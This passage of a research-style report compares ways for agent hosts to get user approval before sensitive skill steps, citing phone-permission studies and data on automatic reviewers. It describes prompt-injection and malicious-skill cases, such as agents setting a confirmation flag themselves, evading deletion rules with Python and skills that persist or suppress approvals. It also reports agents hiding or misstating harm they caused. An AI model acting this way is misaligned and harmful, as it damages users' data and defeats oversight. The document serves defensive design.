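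- *The step cannot be undone.* Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the reports of harm that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss, such as personal files with no backup.
- *It sends data out.* A backup doesn't help here, because nobody can take back a file that a stranger has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to post a user's script on an outside website to get help with debugging.
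- *It uses credentials.* A key lets the agent act with someone's authority, and its owner may have meant it for a different task. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent that got a login error began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
- *It spends money.* The recipient may not return a payment, and the skill's author can't know what the user is willing to pay.
- *It installs software.* The new code can do things that the installation command doesn't mention. The risk is lower for a package the project already lists, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer makes an exception for those.
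- *It changes files that guide later sessions.* *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents run scientific workflows. By default, it asks before any write outside the user's workflow and data folders, because a change to a shell profile or to the agent's own configuration could alter the agent's permissions.

Applying these tests often requires more than the command's name. Sending code with `git push` is routine when it goes to a team's private repository, but it leaks the code if the repository is public. Running `git reset --hard` is fairly harmless when the user has saved all their work in git, but otherwise it can destroy hours of work. Anthropic reports that its reviewer now checks the destination of a push and the state of the repository for a reset.

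A vague request can also make a step sensitive. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

### When two ordinary steps add up to a leak

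Suppose a skill checks whether a website is working. It has the agent read the project's configuration file, which contains the site's address, and then contact a monitoring service the user has already allowed. Neither step looks unusual, but the file also contains a database password, and the skill's instructions tell the agent to send the service the whole file "for diagnosis".

A host that checks each step separately could let an agent read a secret file, because reading changes nothing, and then send the contents to a service, because the user trusts that service. To catch the leak, the host would have to record that the agent had read a secret and require confirmation before the next network request, showing the user the data in it. This would cause false alarms, because any later web search in the session would also require confirmation. The host could instead require confirmation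 only when the outgoing data contains text from the file, but an agent can encode or reword the text so it no longer matches.

### How a host pauses the agent

1. The agent proposes a tool call, for example to upload a file to a certain address.
2. The host compares the call with its rules, which can block it, allow it or require a question.
3. If a rule requires a question, the host pauses the agent before the action starts.
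4. The user sees the details and decides.
5. The host either runs the call or tells the agent that the user refused, and the agent can then look for another way or stop.

Some agents write a short program that uses several tools, so there is no single call to stop. For these, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the program for sensitive tools before running it and waits for a person's confirmation if it finds one.

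A confirmation step may be more useful if the user can answer with more than yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that some products let the user approve a plan and attach comments or changes. With that option, the user with the old branches could have answered, "Yes, but only the ones on my computer."

The host also needs a default for when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a mode that refuses every step that would otherwise prompt a person for confirmation. This is safe, but a scheduled task will fail if it needs a permission nobody foresaw.

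*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source hosts and toolkits. By default, 32 of them had no approval step for calls to tools on MCP servers, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Most of the toolkits leave the choice to the developers who use them. The study didn't cover shell commands or other built-in tools, which a host may treat differently.

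Asking much more often would close most of this gap, but users would also have to answer questions about far more harmless tools. Yao and colleagues paired the 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. If every application asked unless a tool's label marked it as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. Among tools that an automatic search had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs that led to a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

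### Why a sentence in SKILL.md is not enough

In *How to designate certain steps in a skill*, a discussion on the forum of the agent toolkit LangChain, a developer asks how to make a skill's high-risk steps wait for a person's confirmation. A respondent explains that LangChain can't pause the steps themselves, because it loads the skill into the model's context as instructions. The model later acts on them by making tool calls, so the developer has to attach the pause to a tool with the `interrupt_on` setting.

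A skill's allowed-tools list creates these pauses only if a developer collects the lists from all the loaded skills and adds the tools to `interrupt_on`. This would be the opposite of the list's effect in Claude Code, where it removes requests. A malicious author could also avoid a pause by leaving a tool off the list, so it seems safer for the developer to decide which tools are sensitive, whatever the skill's header contains.

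The reply also suggests writing the rule into SKILL.md and calls this the better option. Its example tells the agent to show the user any installation command in full and wait for explicit approval. This is more precise than a setting that pauses every use of a tool. But the host doesn't enforce the rule, so the command will run if the model doesn't ask. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent didn't follow a user's instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the host had removed it while shortening a long conversation. A malicious author would also leave the rule out of SKILL.md.

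A tool that requires the agent to confirm has the same weakness. Yao and colleagues tested a tool that deleted a note only if the call included `confirm=true`. In text the agent would read, they planted an instruction to delete a second note that the user hadn't mentioned. In one set of runs, the planted text didn't mention the flag, but the models could learn about it from the tool's description. The models tried to delete the second note 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the flag themselves, without confirmation from a person.

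Many written rules have no simple equivalent in the host's settings. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) found that only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A rule against running a particular command can become a deny rule, but a rule against committing secrets needs a separate scanner because the built-in controls don't read what is in a commit. The files Yan studied aren't skills, but people write both in the same kind of prose.

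Host rules can also fail if they only match the text of a command. An agent blocked from using the deletion command `rm` can delete the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues counted 77 reports in which the shell offered a way around limits on the host's built-in tools. A rule about deletion is more reliable if the file system or sandbox enforces it, because it then applies to every program the agent runs.

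### What the user should see

The host should build the confirmation request from the actual tool call, not from the agent's description of it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared the two, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read text that trusted software generated from the call. With the generated text, they also refused 16% of harmless actions, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how often a person would notice an attack, but a person also can't notice an extra email recipient that the description leaves out.

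For a skill that uploads a tax form to an outside checking service, a useful request might look like this (the details are invented):

```
Upload a file to an outside service?

File:           /home/ana/taxes/tax-2026.pdf
Destination:    https://api.formcheck.example/upload
                (first use; not named in your request)
Account:        none
Cost:           2.50 euros, paid to FormCheck Ltd
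Can be undone:  no
Active skills:  pdf-forms, tax-check

Agent's explanation (not verified):
"Checks the form for errors before you submit it."

[Upload once]   [Refuse]
```

The full destination and file path let the user notice a strange address or the wrong form. The user can see from the note under the destination that they never mentioned this service. A similar note would also have helped the user whose agent guessed which job to cancel. The request lists all the active skills because the host can't always identify which of them led to the call.

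A payment confirmation should show the amount and the payee together. European payment rules require this for remote payments, and a change to either one cancels the approval. A host can do the same for other actions by running only the exact call it displayed and asking for confirmation again if the call changes.

Even an accurate request shows only the command, not what the code it runs will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a program, which can read the user's private key if the project depends on a malicious package. Checking scripts first, as SkillGuard does, helps only with code that is already in the workspace.

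The user also can't see how the skill has influenced the agent's reasoning. Pan and colleagues point out that a skill can change this reasoning before the agent makes any tool call. For example, a skill's instructions might describe all contracts more than a year old as obsolete. The agent then asks to delete `contracts/2024`, and the request correctly shows the folder. The user can refuse if they know they need the contracts, but they might assume the agent has checked.

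Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them afterwards that something went wrong. In the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false claims in another 11%.

### Asking more about unverified skills

A host could ask for confirmation more often when nobody has checked a skill. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes requiring approval for every irreversible action while an unverified skill is active, even if the skill declared that action. Its author, Alfredo Metere, works at Enclawed and based the proposal on the framework of the same name.

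| Level | What someone has checked | When an irreversible action needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Always |
| Declared | A trusted person has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Only if the action isn't on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to cause damage | Only if the action isn't on the list |
| Formal | Software has proved that the skill stays within its list | Only if the action isn't on the list |

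Metere describes the last level as an aspiration. A valid signature doesn't raise a skill's level, because it shows who signed the skill, not how the skill behaves.

An action counts as reversible if the host has a recent copy of whatever the action changes and can restore that copy without anyone else's help. Overwriting a file is reversible if the host keeps the old version, but sending an email never is.

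Most skills that people install today would be unverified, since the major marketplaces don't require a security review. Metere accepts that asking people to confirm every irreversible action is unworkable, because busy people would start approving without reading. He gives this as the reason to verify skills first.

The rule is a sensible starting point, but it relaxes too much once someone has vouched for a skill. An email skill has to declare that it sends email, so at the second level it could forward a whole inbox without asking for confirmation. The paper is also unclear about actions that aren't on the list. In one passage the host refuses them, and in another it asks for a decision. The operator can leave that decision to a fixed policy or a remote service instead of a person.

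Metere tested a check that compares the log of approved actions with what actually changed. In 27,000 simulated runs, it found every fault he had inserted and raised no false alarms. These runs are evidence that the log check works, but they don't show that verified skills can safely run with fewer confirmations, because the software approved every irreversible action automatically.

### Making steps harmless

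The host has less reason to ask about a step that can't do much damage. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default, in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace. Without network access, a script can't upload a tax form, whatever its instructions are.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user. The proportions depend on the task and the sandbox configuration.

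Sandboxes can also be a poor fit for the work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of this, including sandboxes that stopped users from testing or building their programs. Hosts often respond by offering to run the command again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent can still delete the project it is working on.

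For those files, a host can hold changes back instead of asking about each one. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps the originals until the user reviews and accepts the agent's changes. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed the user less. Holding changes back works well for deletions and bad edits, but it can't recall an email or a leaked password, so YoloFS still asks about sensitive access.

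### Letting a second model review the step

An automatic reviewer can handle many of the steps that isolation doesn't cover. In OpenAI's illustration, a separate agent reviewed the 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox. It approved 713 and refused seven. The main agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a reviewer should read. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their results. Anthropic's reviewer gets only the user's messages and the tool calls, so that neither the agent's arguments nor a malicious web page can persuade it. As a result, it sometimes lacks the context to tell, for example, whether the agent found a job number in a real list or made it up.

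The companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from a study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
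| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The last figure leaves out deletion and tampering. With those included, the Codex reviewer missed 9.8%, although OpenAI considers most of these misses too minor to block. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

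False alarms are rare by comparison. Claude Code's reviewer blocked about 40 of 10,000 harmless real tool calls (0.4%). After each false alarm, the agent usually has to try once more.

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 attacks through planted instructions succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when the same models ran without it. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for a GPT-5.6 model in Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

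Neither reviewer checks every step. OpenAI's checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, and Anthropic's doesn't check file edits inside the project, so a skill that quietly changes a few words in the user's document could get past both.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops work on the current request after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can then approve one refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

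In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. One answer from the user could have settled whether it was. A person's confirmation therefore seems most valuable when a step is dangerous and the only evidence of consent is a vague request.

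Soldani reports that since version 2.1.283, Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who want Claude Code to always ask before a payment or deletion can still write an ask rule for it.

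## Do people decide better when they are asked at the time of use?

People probably decide better on phones when they are asked at the time of use, because they can compare the request with what they are doing. Few people read the permission lists that Android used to show at installation, and fewer understood them. The benefit may not carry over to agents, because a phone permission covers a fixed resource, such as text messages, while an agent may ask to run a command with many effects, and may ask far more often. The usage figures from agents show how often people approve requests, not how well they judge them.

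### What people noticed at installation

Until Android 6.0 came out in October 2015, Android asked about permissions once, at installation. After pressing "Download", the user saw a list of what the app could access and had to accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested how well this worked, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25.

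In the laboratory study, the researchers told people to install a coupon app on their own phones and didn't mention permissions. Of the 24 people in this part of the analysis, four (17%) looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The two results are close, although with only 24 people the laboratory figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

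Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. This looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. About 90% of apps showed a warning. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many did.

Reading the list didn't guarantee understanding it. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and about half the answers contained at least one correct choice. The design caused some of the mistakes. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit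 card, nearly as many as the 30 who thought it let the app make calls.

The permission lists did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of them. Six of the 25 had learned about an app's permissions from user reviews or news articles, so a careful minority may be able to warn everyone else.

Someone who installs a skill often gets less help than this. Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill requires no approval beyond copying the folder. The user can open SKILL.md, which contains much more information than a permission list, but it takes longer to read than the short list that most Android users skipped.

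### What people would have refused

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged every time an app used a protected resource, and occasionally took a screenshot when the resource was sensitive. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed when each was taken, and said whether they would have prevented it.

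The 36 people would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For 79 of those 149 requests, they didn't think the app needed the data for what it was doing. For 49, they objected because the data was private. They also wanted to block 43% of the requests from apps they couldn't see running, compared with 29% of those from visible apps.

People had already approved all of these apps at installation, and in doing so had allowed many accesses they didn't want. This was partly because Android didn't let them accept an app but refuse one of its permissions. They also couldn't tell from the list of permissions they were shown whether an app would check their location while they were using it or while they were playing a game instead.

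Context alone did not reliably tell participants which resource an app had used, so a request has to name the resource as well as arrive at the right moment. Before the researchers revealed the resource, participants tried to pick it from five options. For the requests they went on to reject, they picked correctly 24% of the time, little better than guessing.

A phone also can't ask the user every time an app requests a permission, because apps requested the most sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that asking only once for each combination of app, permission and whether the app was visible would have produced about 34 prompts per person in the first week, and fewer later.

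### How well a first answer holds up

Android 6.0 prompts the user the first time an app needs a sensitive permission, then applies the answer to the app's later requests for that permission. This resembles a lasting grant for an agent's tool call, because the user's decision in one situation also covers situations they haven't seen.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues measured how often that first answer would have been right. They asked each of 131 people roughly once a day, through a phone prompt, whether they would have allowed an app to access what it had just accessed. They collected 4,224 answers over an average of 32 days per person, then worked out how often each way of asking for permission would have matched those answers.

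About half the participants (53%) nearly always gave the same answer, whether yes or no. The other 47% varied their answers, depending partly on whether the app was visible. The table gives the median match for each group.

| When the phone asks | Everyone | People with fixed answers | People with varying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 25% | 6% | 44% |
| On first use | 85% | 93% | 64% |

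The 25% in the installation row shows how poorly blanket approval matched people's wishes. Nobody in the study made a comparable choice at installation. The researchers assumed that installing an app allowed everything, and counted each later "no" as an error. The figure doesn't show how well people would have chosen from a list that let them refuse individual items.

People were also told that their answers would have no effect, so they had nothing to lose by refusing, and they refused 60% of the requests. When real features were at stake, people agreed more often. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people as they answered real requests and found that they accepted 84%. The apps and permissions differed between the two studies, so what people stood to lose by refusing may explain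 only part of the gap.

Among people whose answers varied, the first answer was wrong about a third of the time. Evidence is mixed on whether asking again when the situation changes would fix this. In the 2015 study, a person's first decision matched a later one 51% of the time when the app and permission were the same, and 84% of the time when the app's visibility was also the same. In the 2017 study, taking visibility into account brought no improvement.

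Wijesekera and colleagues did better with a model that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers, other people's answers and the current context. After 12 requests, it matched people's choices 96.8% of the time. A host could use a similar model to skip some requests, but the model would copy the user's bad habits along with the good ones. If someone tends to approve uploads without looking at the address, the model will learn to approve them too. The researchers assumed that nobody would try to fool the model, which would be risky to assume about a skill from a stranger.

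### Reasons, timing and explanations

Bonné and colleagues asked people, on their phones, for their reasons immediately after each decision. Whether people allowed a request depended largely on whether they thought the app should need the permission. They were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, so about one grant in ten may have been reluctant. Women refused requests twice as often as men.

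Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, found a similar pattern among 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Over 30 days, people were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected. They refused requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one.

Those two studies observed whatever requests people happened to get. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, instead ran an experiment varying the timing and the explanation separately. They built working mock-ups of 30 apps, each in four versions. The app asked for a permission either as soon as it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, with or without an explanation. Each of 473 people tried four apps, with a goal for each, such as holding a conference call with colleagues, and then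 said whether they would grant the permission.

More people granted the permission when they were asked at the time the feature needed it, with or without an explanation. Explanations also led more people to grant it and made them feel better about the decision, especially if the request came as soon as the app opened. Without an explanation, people felt better about the decision if they were asked at the time of use.

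These results are useful for designing requests, but people who approve more often and feel better about it haven't necessarily decided better. Elbitar and colleagues measured whether people felt informed, satisfied and in control, not whether they could spot a misleading request. The researchers used only reasonable explanations, which they picked after checking what each app did, but a dishonest developer could write one that is just as reassuring.

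The danger is greater with skills, because the explanation may come from an agent that has already read a malicious skill's instructions. Such explanations misled the language models that Kodathala and colleagues used as approvers, and might well mislead people too.

The experiment also compared two moments after installation, so the closest equivalent for skills is a choice between asking at activation and asking before a step, rather than between asking at installation and asking during use. Phone app developers don't always choose the better moment. Of 2,569 requests that Elbitar and colleagues found in real apps, 70% appeared when the app opened, although their method was more likely to find these, and only 16% came with an explanation. With skills, the host can choose when to ask instead of leaving that decision to the skill's author.

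### From phone permissions to agent commands

Phone users judge a permission request by whether it fits their task. People can do the same when an agent asks them to confirm a step, but not when they install a skill.

People may not understand an agent's requests as well as a phone's. Permission to read text messages never lets an app send them, yet none of the 54 people who answered a question about that permission from Felt and colleagues got it fully right. An agent's request to run a Python script is even harder to understand, because the command doesn't show what the script will do. Users of coding agents may know more about commands than the average phone user knows about permissions, but knowing Python doesn't help someone who sees only the script's name.

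Agents can also ask far more often than phone apps. Under Android's first-use rule, people in the 2017 study would have seen about 12 requests in a month. In OpenAI's Codex example, 720 actions would have interrupted the user even with a sandbox. Someone who runs several agents all day could reach that number quickly. If a few warnings per installation made some Android users stop reading, hundreds of similar requests could plausibly do the same.

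The user may also have lost track of the task by the time the agent asks for approval. On the phones in the 2015 study, 60% of accesses to protected resources happened while the screen was off. Similarly, an agent can work for twenty minutes while its user is in a meeting. Its request comes at the time of use, but the user returns to a command from the middle of a job they haven't been following. They would need a short summary of the agent's logged actions to judge whether the command makes sense.

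Perhaps the largest difference is that the phone studies measured whether decisions matched people's preferences, not whether people could resist an attack. Unexpected requests make people wary, so an attacker has good reason to make a harmful step look expected. The tampered docx skill in Pan and colleagues' tests did this by presenting an upload as a backup. A user who checks only whether the request fits the task might approve it, since backing up a document before editing is sensible.

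### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and it gives approval fatigue as a reason for its automatic mode. But the high approval rate doesn't prove that people click without looking, because most of an agent's requests are probably harmless and a careful person would also approve most of them.

Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *a* the share of harmless requests that a user approves, and *m* the share of harmful ones they approve by mistake. Then:

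approval rate = (1 − *h*)*a* + *hm*

If one request in 100 is harmful (an invented figure), two very different users would both have an approval rate of 93%:

| User | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful action | 93.9% | 0% | 93% |
| Catches none | 92.9% | 100% | 93% |

The overall approval rate hardly depends on whether the reviewer catches harmful requests. An automatic reviewer can't get bored, but it may also approve nearly everything, as OpenAI's did in the Codex example (99%).

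Changes over time are more informative, but they also have more than one explanation. In usage figures Anthropic published in early 2026, new Claude Code users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Users may have grown tired of approving actions, or they may have learned which jobs the agent does well and justifiably trusted it more. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

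Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that some of them had stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead. This can be a sensible way to supervise edits the user can undo, but not emails, which may be sent before the user reacts.

To show that people approve requests carelessly, researchers would have to know which requests were harmful. They could plant a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and see whether people catch fewer of them as the number of requests grows. Measuring reading times would also help. Someone who approves a long, unfamiliar command in half a second hasn't read it, though half a second may be enough for a command they have already seen fifty times.

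### Students who judged skills as authorization decisions

Teaching people what to look for might improve their decisions at installation. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a classroom activity that teaches this. They used it in two cybersecurity-focused courses at the University of Washington Tacoma, one with 12 senior undergraduates and one with 10 graduate students. The students could already review code but hadn't studied agent skills in earlier courses.

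They inspected three skills, each of which did something useful and also gave the agent an authority that a user might not want:

| Skill | What it offers | The authority to question |
|---|---|---|
| rubric-reminder-agent | Remembers the requirements of assignments | Adds text to its own SKILL.md, where it can steer later sessions |
| approval-shortcut-agent | Cuts down on confirmations during routine maintenance | Treats related follow-up actions as already approved |
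| background-reminder-agent | Reminds students of unfinished work | Keeps running after the session ends |

The script in each skill was harmless, so students could find the problem only in the instructions and settings. For each skill, they wrote down its purpose, the evidence of what it authorised, and how that could harm the user. They then recommended approving it, requiring changes or rejecting it. They ran a scanner only after making this recommendation, and then decided whether to revise it. The scanner reported exactly one finding per skill.

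The option to require changes is a good idea because each of the three skills is worth having once it is fixed. The reminder skill, for instance, could save its reminders in an ordinary file instead of SKILL.md. If users can only accept or refuse a skill, they lose the useful part when they refuse, which was also the problem with Android's old lists.

When students found nothing wrong with a skill's script, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. In a survey before the activity, only one of the 11 respondents mentioned reading a skill's instructions, while seven said they would rely on other people's judgement, such as reviews or the source's reputation. Afterwards, six were more specific about needing to check how the agent would behave as well as what the code did.

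The respondents also felt more confident that they could decide what should happen before someone installs or uses a skill. Their average rating rose from 3.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Ten of the 11 said the scanner had added something to their own inspection. One had seen the setting `persistence: true` but only learned from the scanner that it would keep the agent running in the background.

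None of this shows that the students made better decisions. Wen and colleagues treat the ratings as self-reported confidence and didn't collect the worksheets with the students' first and final recommendations. Only half of the 22 students answered the surveys, there was no comparison group, and one instructor taught both courses. Every skill contained a planted problem, so a student who objected to everything would have done well. A better test would include some harmless skills that students should approve.

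An author might realistically try something like the approval-shortcut skill, but its instructions could only stop a model from asking for approval when asking is optional. They wouldn't remove a confirmation that the host enforces.

The students' difficulty suggests a problem with install approval. Even with security training and up to three hours of class time for three short skills, they needed guidance to look beyond the code. An ordinary user with one minute and no worksheet will probably do worse.

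### The experiment that would compare them

None of these studies compares install approval with invocation approval for agent skills. The phone studies suggest that people judge a request better when they can see what it is for. The classroom study did not test requests during use or measure how accurate people's decisions were. A direct comparison would give people the same skills and tasks and change only how the host asks for approval.

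The researchers could recruit people who already use agents at work and assign them at random to one of four groups:

1. People in the first group inspect each skill's folder once, and the host never asks again.
2. The second group gets the skills already installed, and the host asks before each sensitive step.
3. The third group inspects the folders and also answers requests during use.
4. The fourth group sees a short, independent profile of each skill's capabilities at installation, and gets no later requests.

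Pandey and colleagues left open whether a good profile at installation could replace repeated requests. The last group would address that question.

A difference between the first two groups could come from the information they saw rather than the timing, because a request during use includes the actual file or address, while SKILL.md may only describe a type of action. To separate the two effects, a fifth group could see these detailed requests at installation, taken from a trial run. If this group caught as many harmful actions as the second, that would suggest the details matter more than the timing.

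Most skills should be harmless, including some with broad access, so that refusing everything has a downside. The harmful ones should differ in where a person could notice the problem. One could contain a visible instruction to upload files, another could hide the upload in a script, and a third could fetch harmful instructions from a web page that changes after installation.

The study would have to run for several weeks, because a one-hour session can't show much about fatigue. The researchers could plant harmful requests early and late in the study and compare how many of them participants catch in each period. Participants should work with invented data in a disposable environment, and be paid for finished tasks with a deduction for each leak. Without these incentives, they could refuse requests freely, as people could in the 2017 phone study, or approve them freely because nothing of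 theirs would be at risk.

The main results would be the share of harmful actions that each group allowed and the share of harmless ones it refused, along with the tasks people finished and the time they spent. Harmful requests have to be rare, or participants will start to expect them, so the study needs many participants. Suppose one group catches half the harmful requests and another catches 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 93 harmful requests in each group. With two per person, that means at least 47 people per group, and probably more, because someone who misses the first harmful request is likely to miss the second.

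## How do the forms of approval compare on one skill?

For a skill that uploads a report, the best choice is a list of permitted addresses that the host enforces, plus a new approval whenever the skill's files change. In the invented example below, this combination asks the user once in 40 sessions and still intervenes when the upload address changes. Asking about every tool call produces 600 requests and makes the user much less likely to notice the new address. The best choice is different for a skill that only contains writing advice, and for one that deletes things.

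### An invented skill and its requests

All the numbers in this example are invented. A skill called send-report shares a user's report with an outside reporting service. Each use takes five tool calls:

1. Read `reports/latest.docx`.
2. Fetch the service's help page, to see whether the upload address in SKILL.md is still current.
3. Check that the environment contains an access token, which is the key to the user's account.
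4. Upload the report, using the token.
5. Write the time of the upload in a log.

The user has 40 sessions and uses the skill three times in each, which makes 120 uploads.

| When the host asks | Calculation | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | 1 | 1 |
| At the first upload of each session | 40 × 1 | 40 |
| At each activation | 40 × 3 | 120 |
| At each upload | 40 × 3 × 1 | 120 |
| At each tool call | 40 × 3 × 5 | 600 |

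If each answer takes five seconds, 600 requests take 50 minutes and 120 requests take 10 minutes. Version-bound approval and an enforced manifest need only the request at installation, if nothing changes and the manifest covers everything the skill does.

### When the upload address changes

After the first upload in session 25, the address changes to one that an attacker controls. Someone could either edit the address in SKILL.md or rewrite the help page without changing the skill's files. By then the skill has made 73 good uploads, and it will make 47 bad ones if nobody stops it.

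The next table shows what the user sees before the first bad upload if the host checks the skill's hashes at every activation, the upload is a tool call containing the address, and the attacker can't change the approved manifest.

| Form of approval | After an edit to SKILL.md | After a change to the help page |
|---|---|---|
| Install approval | No request | No request |
| Version-bound approval | Request with the new address | No request |
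| Confirming each activation | Request without the address | Request without the address |
| Session grant for any upload | No request | No request |
| Session grant for the old address | Request with the new address | Request with the new address |
| Confirming each upload | Request with the new address | Request with the new address |
| Confirming each tool call | Request with the new address | Request with the new address |
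| Manifest that allows "network" | No request | No request |
| Manifest that names the old address | Request with the new address, or a refusal | Request with the new address, or a refusal |

If each activation needs confirmation, the user has to answer 120 requests, and none of them can reveal this attack. Each request contains the skill's name, purpose and folder, none of which has changed.

The session grant for any upload fails here because the user gave it at the first upload of session 25, when the address was still right. The host won't ask again until session 26, after two bad uploads. If the address had changed before session 25 began, the host's request for that grant would have shown the new address. A grant limited to the old address works in both cases.

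If a script made the upload instead, the request might show only the script's name. A sandbox that lets data out only to named addresses would stop the bad upload either way.

Limiting uploads to a permitted address isn't enough if the attacker has an account with the same reporting service. The rewritten help page could tell the agent to upload the report to that account, and the address would still match the manifest. An approval request that shows the destination account as well as the address could reveal this, so confirming each upload has some value even with a good manifest.

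### The chance of stopping the first bad upload

Suppose a person notices a wrong address half the time when there is one approval request per session, and one time in 20 when there are 15. With three requests, the rate is somewhere in between. These rates are invented too, because nobody has measured them for agent skills.

| Form of approval | After an edit to SKILL.md | After a change to the help page |
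|---|---|---|
| Version-bound approval | 50% | 0% |
| Session grant for the old address | 50% | 50% |
| Confirming each upload | 5% to 50% | 5% to 50% |
| Confirming each tool call | 5% | 5% |
| Manifest that names the old address, if the host asks | 50% | 50% |
| Manifest that names the old address, if the host refuses | 100% | 100% |

The other forms have no chance of stopping it, because the user either gets no request or can't see the address.

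Of the 600 requests for tool calls, 480 are for steps other than the upload. These requests can't show the wrong upload address, so their only effect on this attack is to tire the user. But they could help with a different problem, such as the agent reading the wrong file.

The user's attention to a request depends on the total number of requests from the whole host. If the user's other skills produce hundreds of requests a week, the user may give the one request about send-report as little attention as a constant request, and its chance could fall from 50% towards 5%.

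Refusing unknown addresses outright doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it also stops the skill when the service's address changes for a good reason. Someone then has to check the new address and update the manifest. This seems like little work if the address changes only once every few years.

Combining version-bound approval with a manifest that names the address helps if the attacker edits both the manifest and SKILL.md. The host then prompts the user to approve the changed files, and the user has a 50% chance of noticing. If the attacker edits only SKILL.md and the user approves the edit by mistake, the old manifest still applies to the upload.

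A person who misses the first bad upload may notice a later one. With a 5% chance at each of the 47 bad uploads, the chance of noticing at least one is:

1 − 0.95^47 ≈ 91%

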